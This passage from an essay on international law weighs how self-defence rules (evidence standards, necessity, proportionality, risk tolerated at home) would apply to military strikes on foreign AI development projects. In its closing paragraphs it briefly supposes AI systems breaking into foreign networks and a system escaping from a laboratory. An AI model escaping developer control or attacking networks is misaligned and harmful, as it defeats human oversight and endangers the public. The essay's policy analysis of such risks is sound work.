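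A minimum standard of evidence would be harder to manipulate than a minimum probability. A state might have to show an order to attack, a specific threat, or a system already breaking into foreign networks. This is close to the existing requirements of intention, capability and imminence, so the simplest way to set such a standard is to keep the present law. But a state could then be destroyed by a danger that it had no right to strike because it lacked such evidence.

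### More proof for more force

Wilmshurst places a heavier burden of justification on far-reaching, irreversible actions, which could become a sliding scale. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to hold a shipment of chips, since the state can return them. An air strike would require strong evidence about the targeted building. A campaign across several countries would require near certainty about the whole threat, including what would remain afterwards.

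This would help with mistaken alarms, because the most likely errors would also be the easiest to correct. But a state could divide one campaign into separate strikes and offer only modest evidence for each. To prevent this, a court would have to judge the operation as a whole, as the ICJ did in the *Oil Platforms* case.

A bigger difficulty is that the most dispersed projects would take the most force to stop and be the hardest to observe. In practice the rule would protect a developer that hid its work well. That looks perverse, but a state that does not know where the copies are would fail the necessity test whatever the standard of proof, because it could not show that bombing fifty sites would destroy them.

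### The first limb alone

Another option is to drop the second limb. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* holds that proportionality in self-defence limits force to what is needed to prevent or repel the attack, and that civilian harm has no direct bearing on it, which leaves limits on civilian harm to humanitarian law. Gill likewise says that proportionality is not about matching the defence's harm to the attack's, though he still expects the defence to be "roughly commensurate" with the attack's scale.

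The advantage is that a court can examine whether a strike on a particular target was necessary without estimating how likely the catastrophe was. This test would rule out strikes on oil refineries or airfields unconnected to the AI system, however frightening the system was.

How strict the first limb is, however, depends on what the state may aim to achieve. David Kretzmer argues in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013) that disputes about proportionality are largely disputes about the legitimate ends of self-defence. If the aim is to stop an attack planned for tonight, cutting off the power may be enough. If the aim is to ensure that a country never builds a superintelligence, nothing short of occupation may be enough. Just Security's *Assessing Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* describes a narrow interpretation that would make the limb stricter.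 Under it, the right to use force ends once the state has repelled the immediate threat, and deterring later attacks does not count as self-defence.

Even with a narrow aim, the first limb on its own would allow a government to kill any number of people to prevent a much smaller harm if nothing less harmful would work. Kretzmer therefore still sees a place for weighing the harm that force does against its benefit to the state using it. O'Meara also counts the overall effects on civilians, other states and the international community. The second limb is worth keeping because it can rule out such disproportionate killing, even though it gives odd results when a government puts 8 billion lives on one side of the comparison.

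### Risks a state accepts at home

Blum and Luban suggest another check. A state that uses force to reduce its own risk usually transfers risk to outsiders, many of them innocent, and they argue that it may do this only until its own risk falls to a level it can legitimately be expected to bear. They admit that this level is hard to define. One possible baseline is the risk the country lived with before the conflict, but that might be intolerable for a country that was always under attack.

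One proposed rule of thumb is to compare how much danger a state tolerates from different sources. If its people demand far more protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or environmental hazards, they are probably overestimating the foreign danger. Some difference can be rational, since protecting citizens from attack is one of the main reasons for having a state.

The check would be unusually effective for AI, because the countries best able to bomb a foreign project generally have their own. According to the MIRI drafters, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. An American government that let its own companies continue despite such estimates could hardly claim that a 1 per cent risk from a Chinese company was unbearable.

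The United States could answer that it trusts its own engineers and can shut their systems down. That distinction is reasonable if the fear is that China will use AI to attack, because an American company is unlikely to attack its own country. It is much weaker if the fear is that developers will lose control, since a system that escaped from a laboratory in California would be no safer for Americans than one that escaped from Hangzhou.
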